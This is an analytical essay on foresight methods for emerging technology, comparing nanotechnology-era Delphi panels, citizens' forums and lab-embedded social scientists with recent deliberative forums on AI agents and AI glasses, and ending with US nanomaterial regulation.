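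How the organisers asked a question affected the answers. Members rated citizens' participation as highly desirable but ranked it last against other priorities. The choice of members probably affected the results too. Only two people from industry answered the first questionnaire and one the second, and 80% of the panel opposed relying on companies to regulate themselves. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and mention an earlier Delphi study in which formal regulation and citizens' juries were among the least popular measures.

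Their study departed from the usual method by not showing the panel the full results of the first round and by letting new members join for the second. They made both changes to gather as many different views as possible, but the result was closer to a pair of linked surveys, so we cannot tell whether the experts would have changed their minds after reading one another's arguments. Because the questions were mostly about policy, the answers also reveal little about how people and firms will respond to agents.

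A horizon scan, a search for early signs of change, comes closer to that. For *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, Zable and Verhulst (2026) brought together 19 practitioners from governments, international bodies, companies and research institutes in two workshops. The participants named developments they thought people were overlooking, discussed their causes and tested them against their own experience. One case was a navigation app in Taiwan that showed drivers when a red light would change. The official timings were on a protected government network, but the company had worked them out from the movements of its users' vehicles.

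Zable and Verhulst drew seven "signals" from these discussions, and together some of them describe a clear higher-order effect. AI companies collect data that public bodies and volunteers have put online for everyone. The automated traffic makes the websites more expensive to run, and the data providers get little in return. Some providers may respond by restricting access, and researchers who have never used AI would then lose the data too.

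Zable and Verhulst attach no probabilities to their signals, and they acknowledge that some participants may have deferred to others because they talked face to face. They kept developments that came up in both workshops and from several kinds of institution, and set aside those that reflected one institution's circumstances. This rule guards against giving too much weight to one person's preoccupation, but it would also discard an early sign of change that only one institution could see.

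### A scenario for AI agents

The best-known recent scenario about AI agents is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. They had run about 25 role-playing exercises and taken comments from more than 100 people. The story follows an AI company month by month as it uses agents to speed up its own research. It has two endings, one where the race with China continues and one where the company slows down. Readers can check the dated events against what happens, which they could never do with the scenes from NanoFutures. But the main characters are the company and two governments, and ordinary users are mostly in the background.

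A scenario about higher-order effects would begin with the users. Suppose a railway company owes £10 to each passenger whose train is badly late. Every month 100,000 passengers qualify, but only 40% bother to claim, so the company pays £400,000.

1. A passenger's agent notices that a train was late, files a claim and collects the £10. The agent's developer can test this with a single passenger.
2. Half the passengers get such agents. If they are a typical half, claims rise to 70,000 and the company pays £700,000. If the people who always claimed are the first to get agents, it pays only £500,000. A survey could narrow this down.
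3. The company responds. It could run its trains more punctually, raise fares, pay only for longer delays or design a claim form that agents cannot complete. **Here the experts would have to guess.**
4. The response reaches passengers without agents. Punctual trains would help them and higher fares would hurt them. An awkward form would cost time to people who had always claimed by hand, and some would give up.
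5. The government steps in, perhaps by making the company pay every delayed passenger automatically, after which nobody needs an agent to claim.

The third step is harder than the first two because the company has several reasonable options, and knowing how agents work does not help much in choosing between them. Precedents help a little. When firms began claiming compensation for airline passengers, Ryanair required passengers to apply to it directly first, but a railway under a strict regulator might not be able to do that.

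A Delphi panel could add to the scenario here. Its members should be people who have run railways or handled claims, who would be more useful than AI researchers. Anonymity would also help because a manager might admit in private that the company would make claiming harder, but probably not in front of a regulator. The organiser could ask for the probability of each of the four responses and score the answers once the company had acted. Questions about step 5 should wait until then, because adding four options for the government would give the panel 16 paths to consider.

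## Deliberation by members of the public

Railway managers may be good at guessing how their company would respond to agents that claim compensation, but passengers, including those without agents, have at least as much right to decide which response would be fair. Congress told the nanotechnology programme to seek the public's views, and CNS-ASU made its largest attempt to do so in March 2008 with the National Citizens' Technology Forum. Technology companies have since taken part in similar events about AI agents.

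### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The organisers adapted the Danish consensus conference, in which participants write a report containing only recommendations they can all accept. In Denmark a public body, the Board of Technology, then takes the recommendations to parliament and the press. Scholars at North Carolina State University added online sessions so that people across a much larger country could take part together.

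Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens’ Technology Forum*, report that 74 people took part, at universities in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. Most sites had 9 to 15 participants, who had answered newspaper and internet advertisements and received $500 each for finishing. They discussed human enhancement, meaning the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science to improve people's abilities. The forum lasted a month:

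1. Before the first meeting, everyone filled in a questionnaire and received a 61-page briefing, which included the six NanoFutures scenes. A manager from the Danish Board of Technology and the director of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies had reviewed drafts for balance.
2. Each group spent a weekend together discussing the briefing and listing its concerns.
3. All six groups joined nine two-hour online discussions, which they conducted by typing. In some of them, experts on subjects such as brain implants and medical regulation answered questions.
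4. Each group met for a second weekend and wrote a report that its members could all endorse. Everyone then filled in another questionnaire.

All six groups doubted that regulation of these technologies would be effective. Some wanted a new agency, while others preferred to strengthen the Food and Drug Administration. All six also wanted more information for the public, including school lessons and more forums like this one. Five groups called for fair access to enhancements, and five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancing healthy people. Four wanted ethicists to have a formal role in decisions.

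Three groups wanted to protect people's right to refuse an enhancement. An office worker who refused a memory chip would be at little disadvantage if one colleague in a hundred had one, but if nearly all of them did, employers might stop hiring people without chips. This higher-order effect depends on how many people have the chip. The groups raised the right to refuse even though the scenes didn't say how many people owned the products they described.

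The questionnaires show how individual opinions changed:

| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement will exceed the risks | 82% | 66% |
| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Hopeful about the technologies | 98% | 98% |
| Worried that the average family could not afford enhancements | 63% | 76% |
| Government should guarantee access if enhancements cost too much | 57% | 63% |
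| Insurers should pay for most enhancements | 74% | 55% |

The fall from 82% to 66% amounts to about 12 people, and the answers to another question give a different impression. When people were asked whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, they could say that they had no opinion. At first 55% did so, but only 3% did afterwards. The share who expected the benefits to be greater doubled, from 23% to 46%, while the share who expected the risks to be greater rose from 6% to 28%. Among people with an opinion, the share who expected the benefits to be greater fell slightly, from 51% to 47%.

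So many of the 82% probably had no firm view at the start. Deliberation seems to have turned vague optimism into definite opinions, some favourable and some not. Participants had supported bionic eyes before the forum, but by the end they opposed every enhancement on the questionnaire except an implant that would catch diseases early.

### Objections to the forum

People who volunteer to discuss brain chips for a month are unlikely to be representative of the public. Of the participants, 31% had been to graduate school, compared with 9% of the population, and 41% called themselves liberal, compared with 25%. Only 9% were Republicans, compared with 27% nationally. Michael Cobb, the political scientist who oversaw the forum's data, later examined the results in more detail in *Creating informed public opinion* (2011). He writes that more than 350 people applied, but that they were too unrepresentative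 for the organisers to select participants at random. Attempts to recruit more people who weren't Democrats failed.

The organisers replied that the participants were broadly representative, and the group did come close to the national figures on sex, race and age. The people who dropped out were disproportionately wealthy and highly educated, so the remaining group was more like the public. But it still had few conservatives, so the 63% support for a government guarantee probably overstates how much support there would have been if the whole country had held the same discussions.

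Small groups can also talk their members into agreement. Hamlett and colleagues checked whether participants had signed reports that they privately rejected, and found that 81% endorsed almost every major point in their group's report, while only 3% objected to many. This is good evidence that few people were hiding their disagreement, but it can't rule out that group pressure had changed what they privately thought. The spread of final opinions about risks and benefits is some evidence against this, since a strong pull towards one view would have left fewer people on each side.

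The agreement among the six reports is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had worked independently. All six groups had read the same briefing, questioned the same experts and heard one another's concerns online. If the briefing made regulation sound weak, they could all have come to doubt regulation for that reason.

The online sessions were unpopular. Before the forum, 18% of participants preferred to deliberate online and 33% in person. Afterwards, only 3% preferred online and 70% in person. Participants may still have learned from the online sessions, but their dislike matters because these sessions were the main way the six sites could work as a national forum.

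Critics of such events have also complained that the organisers decide what people will talk about. The subject here, human enhancement, was one of CNS-ASU's own research themes. Participants read about bionic eyes and a drug to stop prisoners escaping, although in 2008 shops were already selling sunscreens and socks that contained nanomaterials. Hamlett and colleagues say that the briefing set the subject but that participants had significant control over which issues to raise within it. Three groups raised toxicity, waste and other environmental concerns, and they might have said more about these if the organisers had asked about products on sale.

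Nobody in government had to respond to the reports. The forum was a university research project, with no Board of Technology to take its recommendations to Congress. Participants seem to have recognised this by the end, when they felt more competent to discuss such issues but less confident that their opinions could affect political outcomes.

Hamlett and colleagues defend the forum mainly by citing what ordinary people achieved in it. Participants' average score on a test of six factual questions rose from 4 to 5.3. They also asked experts searching questions and wrote detailed recommendations, which the organisers argue officials and companies should consider carefully. These results are good evidence that the public can understand new technology, but they don't show that a month-long forum is the best way to find out what an informed public thinks. Cobb wanted researchers to compare such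 forums with cheaper methods before recommending them.

### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents

In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum with six companies with products to design: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people took part, in nationally representative samples from the United States and India. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for accuracy and balance.

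The lab uses a method called Deliberative Polling. Participants answer a survey, study a briefing, discuss proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the survey again. They don't have to reach a consensus or write a report, which reduces the pressure to agree. But they can vote only on the organisers' proposals, so a concern like the right to refuse enhancements would not appear in the results unless an organiser had thought of it.

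Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum favoured using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to protect their privacy or get their approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to suit their culture, and preferred agents that asked about their customs over ones that guessed from their language or location. Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives percentages for these findings.

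It is unclear what difference the results made to the companies. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that they underscored the importance of the company's focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Rob Sherman of Meta said that the forum showed how companies and researchers could work together to make agents responsive to their users. Neither named a product that had changed. Cohere was already working on security and privacy, so its statement would be equally true if the forum had had no influence. A company could provide better evidence by recording its plans before a forum and later publishing what it changed and why it rejected any recommendations.

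The lab continued the work with an invitation-only symposium in July 2026. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* promised that the symposium would lead to guidelines for building agents. Its topics included trust, public knowledge of AI and the obstacles people face in adopting it. An organiser who treats low adoption as an obstacle to overcome may be slow to ask whether some markets would work better with fewer agents.

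Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said a second Industry-Wide Forum would take place in 2026 with more companies and a wider range of questions. Stanford FSI's *Information Technology*, which lists the parent institute's research and events, showed no results from the second forum by late November 2026.

### What the two forums asked

In 2008, participants considered how enhancements might affect a whole society, including people who could not afford them or did not want them. The two guiding questions Meta lists for the 2025 forum are how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Almost all the published findings are about how an agent should treat its owner. The clearest exception is that participants wanted to know when they were interacting with an agent, which could be working for somebody else.

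The organisers had said openly that they wanted to learn about customers. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* promised to "improve product market fit by giving companies foresight into what users want". Foresight here means knowing what people will buy, whereas CNS-ASU used the word for imagining several futures. The narrower question of what users want is also one that a company can act on by itself. PayPal can make its agent ask before spending money, but it can't decide how many of its customers' neighbours use other companies' agents.

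Other deliberations about agents have had a similar focus. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that advised on the 2025 forum, surveyed more than 1,000 people itself. The questions in its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* include what leeway agents should have "when they act on behalf of users". In October 2024 Meta and Stanford asked nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey how proactive agents should be and how much they should behave like humans. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports that the discussions also covered consent and transparency.

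These are sensible questions about first-order effects, but public conflict over AI can start with people who have no agent. In a working paper summarised by Stanford FSI, Paci and Russell studied American reactions to plans for new data centres, which house the computers that run AI. They found that announcing a data centre had no detectable effect on local opposition before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Since then, an announcement has raised the chance of organised opposition in a given quarter by six percentage points. Having agents ask for their owners' approval does not address the objections of people who live near a data centre.

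Some supporters of the Stanford forums hope the forums will prevent this sort of conflict. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) says they could help society move towards collaboration with AI "rather than resistance or fear". Some backers of nanotechnology had hoped for the same. Forums that mostly ask about people's own agents will give companies little warning of objections from everyone else.

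### Glasses that everyone wears

Meta and Stanford came closer to asking about saturation in another forum that November, on glasses with built-in AI that can record what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the results for 319 people in the United States. The organisers asked participants for their views on the glasses as they are now, and then put the same proposals to them for a future in which many people wear them. For the proposals about recording, that future was ten years away. Support after deliberation was almost the same in both cases:

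| Proposal | Glasses today | Glasses commonly worn |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer controls what the glasses record | 85.5% | 82.6% |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask the wearer first | 46.0% | 40.5% |
| The glasses record whatever they choose without asking | 16.0% | 16.2% |
| People decide for themselves how to use them in public | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| Governments decide how people can use them in public | 38.9% | 37.0% |
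| There are no rules for using them in public | 24.3% | 26.2% |

Saturation should matter a good deal to people without glasses. Suppose ten strangers are within earshot in a café. If each has a 1% chance of recording, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is recording. If each has a 20% chance, that rises to about 89%, and customers might reasonably stop discussing anything private. Giving every wearer full control over recording does not help people without glasses, because the wearers can all choose to record.

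Participants worried about bystanders, and some thought regulation would be necessary if everyone else wore the glasses. Their votes may have changed so little because the organisers described a world with more glasses but not the consequences, such as cafés banning the glasses or friends becoming more guarded. The proposals about recording also asked participants to imagine themselves as wearers. Since the same people answered both sets of questions, some may have repeated their first answers to be consistent.

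Discussion did change some opinions about the current glasses. Support for having no rules in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. The lab also surveyed a control group that didn't take part, but its report compares the two groups only before the event, so readers can't tell how much opinion would have changed without the discussions.

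The online format had improved since 2008. Participants now talked by video in small groups, while software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet people to speak. More than 90% agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, and 87% found the event valuable. However, 20% thought that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. This complaint is serious because one of the organisers is a company that sells the glasses.

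The share of participants who thought AI had good effects on their own lives also rose, from 38.2% to 47.2%. In 2008, by contrast, deliberation had made people more worried. The difference might be due to the organisers' interests or to the questions asked, because people can find AI useful in their own lives and still worry about its effects on society. Organisers could separate these explanations by giving half the participants a briefing from the company and half a briefing from its critics, then asking everyone about both their own lives and society.

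### Who asks, and who has to answer

A public authority can ask people about rules that apply to everyone. In 2026 Snohomish County, in Washington state, asked residents how its own government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected people met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county can act on these recommendations itself, whereas CNS-ASU and Stanford could not act on theirs. But the assembly did not consider what happens when residents use agents to deal with the county.

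*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports on an October 2025 poll of 202 people across the country and 52 in Colorado about the proposals in Colorado's AI law. That law deals with algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, and not with agents, but the same method could test a rule that limits everyone's agents.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that would be independent of AI companies and national governments and represent the diversity of humanity. Such an assembly could choose questions that a company would rather avoid. It would also face the problem of the 2008 forum, because an independent assembly may have no one who is obliged to respond to it.

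Others have tried using agents to make deliberation cheaper. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) compared a policy discussion among agents representing people with one among people themselves. The researchers asked participants whether their agents had represented their opinions accurately, and whether an agent should defend its owner's opinions or adapt them as new information came up. Agents built on one model might misrepresent many people in the same way, just as the 300 households' agents all chose the same roofer. An agent that gives its owner's current opinion also can't show what the owner would think after a weekend of discussion, which is what these forums are meant to find out.

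### Asking about collective effects

Suppose 60 people in a town are looking for a flat and 20 flats are available. If each person applies for three, the landlords receive 180 applications. If each person has an agent that applies for all 20, the landlords receive 1,200, and 40 people still go without. Landlords might respond by charging for applications or by letting only to people they know.

A forum could put two questions to the participants:

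- **Your own agent:** if other people's agents have no limit, how many flats should yours be able to apply for?
- **Everyone's agents:** how many flats should each agent be able to apply for, including yours?

A participant could sensibly answer "all 20" when asked about their own agent and "five" when asked about everyone's. Holding back alone would put them at a disadvantage, whereas a common limit would cut the total to 300 applications. If many participants answered this way, the forum would have found support for a shared rule. A company that asked only about people's own agents would conclude that its customers wanted no limit.

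The briefing should also state how many people have agents. Organisers could divide 300 participants at random into three groups of 100 and tell each group about a town where a different share of tenants use agents (10%, 50% or 90%), so that nobody is asked the same question twice. A difference of about 14 percentage points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance, but organisers would need a somewhat bigger gap, or more participants, to allow for people influencing one another in discussion.

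Each version should include how landlords have responded. The forum on glasses left out how cafés and other institutions would respond. Since nobody knows what landlords will do, the organisers could describe two or three possibilities, such as an application fee and a lottery. Participants are well placed to say which of these would be fair, but they can't predict any better than anyone else which will happen.

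Tenants without AI agents should take part, and so should some landlords. Before anyone votes, each small group should have time to add effects that the briefing missed, as the groups in 2008 did when they raised the right to refuse. A participant who has been refused a flat may know that landlords already favour applicants who can view a flat the same day. Agents that book viewings within seconds would then shut out people who can't leave work, and a limit on applications would not solve that problem.

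The results should go to whoever can set a common limit, which a single developer can't do. Six developers could adopt a limit together, although competition law may restrict what they can agree. A city council might be able to impose one on everybody. The recipient should promise beforehand to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, so that participants can see which ones it rejected and why.

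## Social scientists working inside laboratories

A social scientist working in a laboratory can question researchers while they are still making a decision, and they could act on a concern the same afternoon, whereas a citizens' panel may wait months for an answer to its recommendations. CNS-ASU's main attempt to put social scientists in laboratories was Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). Its leader, Erik Fisher, had developed the method during nearly three years among engineers at the University of Colorado.

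### How STIR works

A social scientist or philosopher joins a laboratory for about 12 weeks, attends its meetings and talks to a few researchers every week about decisions they are making. The visitor asks what opportunity the researcher sees, which considerations matter, what the alternatives are and what outcomes to expect. The researchers decide for themselves whether to change anything. They answer the same interview questions at the start and end of the visit, so the visitor can compare their answers.

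The theory behind STIR is "midstream modulation". Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham (2006), in *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, distinguish upstream decisions about what to fund, midstream research, and downstream regulation and use. They present the midstream as a way around Collingridge's dilemma, because researchers are learning what the technology can do while they can still alter it. "Modulation" means adjusting work that is already under way, and it has three stages:

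1. **De facto:** social factors already shape the researcher's decisions, but the researcher doesn't think about them.
2. **Reflexive:** the researcher notices them.
3. **Deliberate:** the researcher weighs them on purpose.

One of the Colorado engineers was growing carbon nanotubes, which need a catalyst. Fisher (2008), in *Laboratory Engagements*, breaks down one of the engineer's decisions like this:

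- **Opportunity:** nanotubes might grow inside a fibre.
- **Considerations:** the fibre was awkwardly small and nobody knew whether the result would be useful, but the engineer thought it was worth a try.
- **Alternatives:** at first the engineer could think only of ferrocene, an iron compound, as the catalyst. Later the engineer suggested ferrofluid, a liquid containing tiny magnetic particles.
- **Outcome:** the experiment with ferrocene failed, but ferrofluid worked. The engineer's 2007 dissertation describes growing nanotubes inside quartz tubes and fibres as narrow as 50 micrometres.

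During these conversations the engineer remarked that ferrocene was messy. The mess had always been a drawback, but once the engineer had mentioned it, it could be a reason to choose another catalyst. Fisher lists the switch to ferrofluid among the engineer's changes to environmental, health and safety practice. But ferrofluid also worked where ferrocene had failed, so the engineer might have chosen it without considering safety.

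### What changed, and compared with what

Fisher followed three engineers in Colorado. The engineer who tried ferrofluid also changed a disposal method, altered an experimental set-up and drew up safety rules. Fisher found that all three became more aware of the social side of their decisions. He doesn't describe a comparison laboratory, so that engineer might have written the safety rules anyway as the work progressed.

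The NSF then paid for twenty studies by ten doctoral students, each of whom was to work in two similar laboratories in different places. A student could compare two countries or universities, but could not learn what would have happened without a visitor, because both laboratories had one.

Other researchers joined, and the project ended with 30 studies in 13 countries. According to its final report, reproduced by Grantome, laboratory researchers came to see their work differently in 93% of the studies and made practical changes to procedures or research directions in 66%.

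One of these changes could have affected people outside the laboratory. Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, describe a researcher who dismissed a discussion about disposing of nanomaterials as "a waste of time". Soon afterwards he stopped throwing the materials out with the municipal waste and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous. The group could not settle the question, and he concluded that such discussions can reveal gaps in policy.

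Other changes mainly helped the researchers themselves. One researcher, who was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates, got useful results after switching from the wet part of the cycle to the dry part. Another laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours. The 66% is therefore not the share of laboratories that changed something for the public's benefit.

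The visitors were free to use Fisher's four questions or not, which allows a rough comparison:

| Use of the four questions | Studies | Studies that recorded a change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the questions may not have caused it. Visitors may have stopped asking them in laboratories that showed little interest. The visitors also recorded the changes themselves, and someone who goes through a researcher's decisions every week will notice more changes, including some that would have happened anyway.

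Daan Schuurbiers came closest to a controlled experiment. For *What happens in the Lab* (2011), he recruited eight PhD students in molecular biology, four in Delft and four at Arizona State University. He followed four of the eight for 12 weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory, and only interviewed the other four before and after. He doesn't report how the second group's answers changed, and each student in it belonged to the same research group as one he followed, so they could have picked up ideas from a colleague or from Schuurbiers's talks.

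The clearest change in behaviour followed one of those talks. Schuurbiers told a research group that some of its members touched cupboards while wearing contaminated gloves, and the group began to argue about safety rules. A few days later, several people had started wearing their lab coats again. One had been meaning to for some time but expected to "raise some eyebrows", and started after seeing a colleague in a coat. Even in a small laboratory, people's behaviour depended partly on how many others had already changed.

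Schuurbiers also found a moral choice that a student had presented as a technical one. The student could put either a mouse gene or a human gene into a micro-organism. He had discussed with his supervisors how well each gene would work, but he told Schuurbiers that he was uneasy about using human DNA. He had already chosen the mouse gene, so the conversation made him more aware of his reasons without changing his decision.

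### STIR in a company

Companies do most research and development, so Steven Flipse tried the method at DSM, a Dutch firm with more than 22,000 employees. The company assigned him five researchers, who were developing a micro-organism to make a product from renewable materials. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) report in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* that he added economic considerations to the questions and recorded about 60 hours of interviews. They measured change by comparing each person's first and last interviews and by looking for the three stages in the interviews in between. They describe no comparison group.

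All five researchers became more aware of the social side of their work, and one organised a symposium for colleagues on communicating science. In Flipse and colleagues' most detailed example, the business department had stopped a geneticist from presenting results at a conference. He first defended openness in science. Later he argued that a talk would help convince the market that DSM's process was greener than a rival one, and he got permission.

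Flipse and colleagues count this as deliberate modulation because the geneticist used social and economic considerations on purpose. But he had wanted to give the talk from the start, and he learned only how to persuade his managers. Flipse had also discussed the matter with the executives himself, which may have helped as much as the new argument.

Flipse and colleagues acknowledge that people may have told the interviewer what he wanted to hear and that old habits could return. They also report that the managers saw the value for individual researchers but had hoped for a clearer benefit to the company. Even so, DSM later employed two ethnographers to study its research and development.

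There is little evidence about how long the effects of such visits last. Eighteen months after one of Schuurbiers's studies, the laboratory's director said that some changes had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought a change lasted only if it related to what motivated the student's own research. *The implementation of embedded researchers in policy, public services, and commercial settings* (2024), which maps studies of similar placements in other fields, concludes that the nature and durability of the placements' effects are uncertain.

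### Who sets a laboratory's goals

A social scientist working in a laboratory may persuade a researcher to use a safer catalyst, but neither of them decides the laboratory's purpose. Wynne (2011), in *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa*, praises Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) but argues that funders, sponsors and users shape research before laboratory work begins. More thoughtful researchers may not be enough to redirect a technology unless these groups also examine their own assumptions.

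Wynne's example is British research on genetically modified crops. After years of protest in which campaigners destroyed field trials, the main public funder of crop science published a review in 2004 that took the public's concerns into account. The review gave more priority to research that did not involve genetic modification, and from 2007 a new programme began to redirect the money, which led researchers to study different questions.

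The example supports Wynne's point about funders, but not necessarily his remedy, which is to run exercises like STIR with funders, industrial sponsors and other influential bodies. The British funder had been under pressure from a national controversy. A funder under no pressure could refuse to take part, and Wynne expects that some will.

Schuurbiers accepts that work in laboratories would benefit from action at the institutional and policy levels, and his interviews show why. Students told him that society gains most when scientists are free to follow their curiosity, yet private sponsors paid for most of their projects and limited that freedom. Schuurbiers could help them notice the contradiction, but they could not change the sponsors' contracts. He also depended on his hosts' goodwill, so he had to avoid criticism that would damage the relationship.

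### Social scientists at AI companies

Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, mention AI among the fields that have used STIR, though their own study followed four researchers on a German covid-19 project. One of the four at first counted only project partners and companies as stakeholders, but later included anybody in a public space. Someone designing an AI agent could similarly come to consider people who deal with the agent but don't own it.

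AI companies can also hire social scientists permanently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team that studies AI's effects on society. Deep Ganguli started it alone when the company was only a research laboratory, and its early questions included which human values a future product should hold. The Verge's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* describes the team as nine people looking for "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise. The article found no direct counterpart at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors, whose safety teams concentrate on direct harms such as scams.

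The team has had difficulty with the part of the job that STIR was designed for. The Decoder podcast episode *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025) reports that the team publishes potentially damaging research but struggles to make its findings influence Anthropic's products directly. Its publications are evidence that the company allows awkward research, but not that engineers built anything differently because of it.

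Anthropic has since moved the team into a new Anthropic Institute, along with its economists and the staff who test its models' most dangerous abilities. Machine learning engineers and social scientists will therefore work in one organisation. But Anthropic says the institute's goal is to tell the world what the company is learning and to work with outsiders on the risks, and the institute could do both well without changing any agent.

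Company researchers have better access than a 12-week visitor, but they depend even more on the organisation they study. Anthropic's chief executive has warned that AI could replace half of entry-level office jobs in five years or less, and Ganguli's team at the company studies how its product affects employment. Ganguli called this "a real tension" in remarks quoted in Hvylya's *Both Sides of Our Mouths*.

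A large AI company could run the experiment that the nanotechnology programme never ran. If it had 20 teams building agents, it could place a social scientist in ten of them, chosen at random, and have all 20 record their main design decisions. After a year, outside reviewers who did not know which teams had a social scientist could judge how far each team had reduced harm to people who don't use its agent. The company could also publish the proposals its engineers rejected and why. Teams might copy one another, as the students in Schuurbiers's study could have done, so the experiment would work best with teams that seldom meet.

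### What one company can decide

Even a successful experiment of this kind would cover only the company's own decisions. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) describes a coal mine where new machinery should have greatly increased each worker's output. The miners were so dissatisfied that they slowed down, and the gains disappeared. A social scientist working with the machinery's designers might have persuaded them to talk to miners, but could not have determined how the miners would respond.

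Designers of AI agents also have to consider other companies' agents. Suppose 50 households a week need a plumber in a town with 25 plumbers. If each household phones three plumbers for a quote, the average plumber gets six requests a week. If every household instead has an agent that asks 20 plumbers, the average plumber gets 40 requests a week but still wins only two jobs. If a quote takes 15 minutes, that plumber spends ten hours a week on quotes, mostly for jobs that go to someone else, and plumbers may start charging for quotes.

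A social scientist at one of the companies points this out, and its engineers limit their agent to three requests. The effect depends on the company's share of the market:

| Households using the limited agent | Requests per plumber each week |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40 |
| 10% | 37 |
| 50% | 23 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 100% | 6 |

A company with 90% of the market could solve most of the problem by itself, but one with 10% would hardly reduce the plumbers' work. Its customers would choose from three quotes while their neighbours chose from 20, and some would probably switch to a rival. If plumbers then charged for quotes, the customers who stayed would have to pay as well.

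The engineers don't know how plumbers will respond, either. Plumbers might get agents of their own that can prepare a quote in seconds, and then the limit would have reduced customers' choice for little benefit. The social scientist could still add a fifth question to Fisher's four, and ask both plumbers and engineers what would happen if every agent did the same. If the answer was that plumbers would start charging for quotes, a company with a small market share would need a limit that covered its rivals too.

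## What foresight changed in law and regulation

Usually only a government can set a limit that covers every company's AI agents. Two rules on nanomaterials, one American and one European, show how long governments took to act on early warnings and which warnings they used.

### New materials under old laws

Christopher Bosso, a political scientist who had studied the politics of pesticides, looked for lessons in nearly 90 papers on governing nanotechnology, published from 2003 to 2013. In *Settling into the midstream* (2016), he argues that nanomaterials came to market under laws that the US Congress had written for chemicals about 40 years earlier, and that fundamental reform was unlikely without a perceived crisis.

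The main law was the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. To get it passed, its supporters agreed to let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without systematic testing. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to review new chemicals. But *EPA Proposes Reporting Requirements for Nanoscale Materials*, a note by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, explains that a nanoscale version of a chemical already on EPA's list did not count as new if it had the same molecules. A paint company could therefore switch to much smaller particles of a listed pigment without notifying EPA, even if the smaller particles behaved differently in the lungs.

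EPA had more control over materials that did count as new, such as many carbon nanotubes. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* reports more than 160 notices for new nanoscale chemicals since 2005. The agency has limited how companies may use some of these materials and required protective equipment or further tests for others.

EPA found it much harder to remove an existing chemical from sale. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of its ban on asbestos, and Bosso writes that EPA had not tried to use the Act that way since. People who warned that nanotubes might be the next asbestos were therefore appealing to an agency that had been unable to keep most of its asbestos ban in force.

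Bosso found that scholars' early papers defined nanotechnology and warned against repeating the conflict over genetically modified crops. From about 2006, more papers described gaps in the safety data and the law. After 2010, scholars increasingly proposed voluntary codes, industry standards and private certification. Bosso attributes this shift partly to resignation about the chances of changing the law.

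Congress reformed the Act in 2016 without a disaster to prompt it. The Act now requires safety reviews of chemicals already on sale and limits what companies can keep confidential. Bosso considered the changes modest, but in 2024 EPA used the reformed law to ban the only type of asbestos still used in the United States. His claim that fundamental reform needs a crisis is hard to refute, because its defenders can say that any reform made without one was not fundamental.

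### How much the government spent on looking ahead

In 2010 a series of critical news articles accused the government of neglecting the dangers of nanoparticles. The federal office that coordinated the programme replied that spending on environmental, health and safety research had tripled since 2005. By the figures that Bosso gives, it had risen about 2.6 times:

| Research | Period | Federal spending | Share of federal nanotechnology spending |
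|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, health and safety | 2005 | $34.8 million | About 3% |
| Environment, health and safety | 2010 | $91.6 million | About 5% of $1.7 billion |
| Social implications | First four years of the NNI | About $10 million | Under 0.4% of $2.7 billion |

The last row comes from *Too Little, Too Late* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005), written before the two social science centres opened. The paper points out that the Human Genome Project had to spend five per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social research. The same share of the nanotechnology money would have been $135 million.

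Bennett and Sarewitz also blame their own profession. Between 1985 and 2000, novelists published at least 37 books about futures with nanotechnology, but scholars of science and society showed almost no interest until federal funding became available. The scholars therefore had little part in framing the public debate or designing the research programme.

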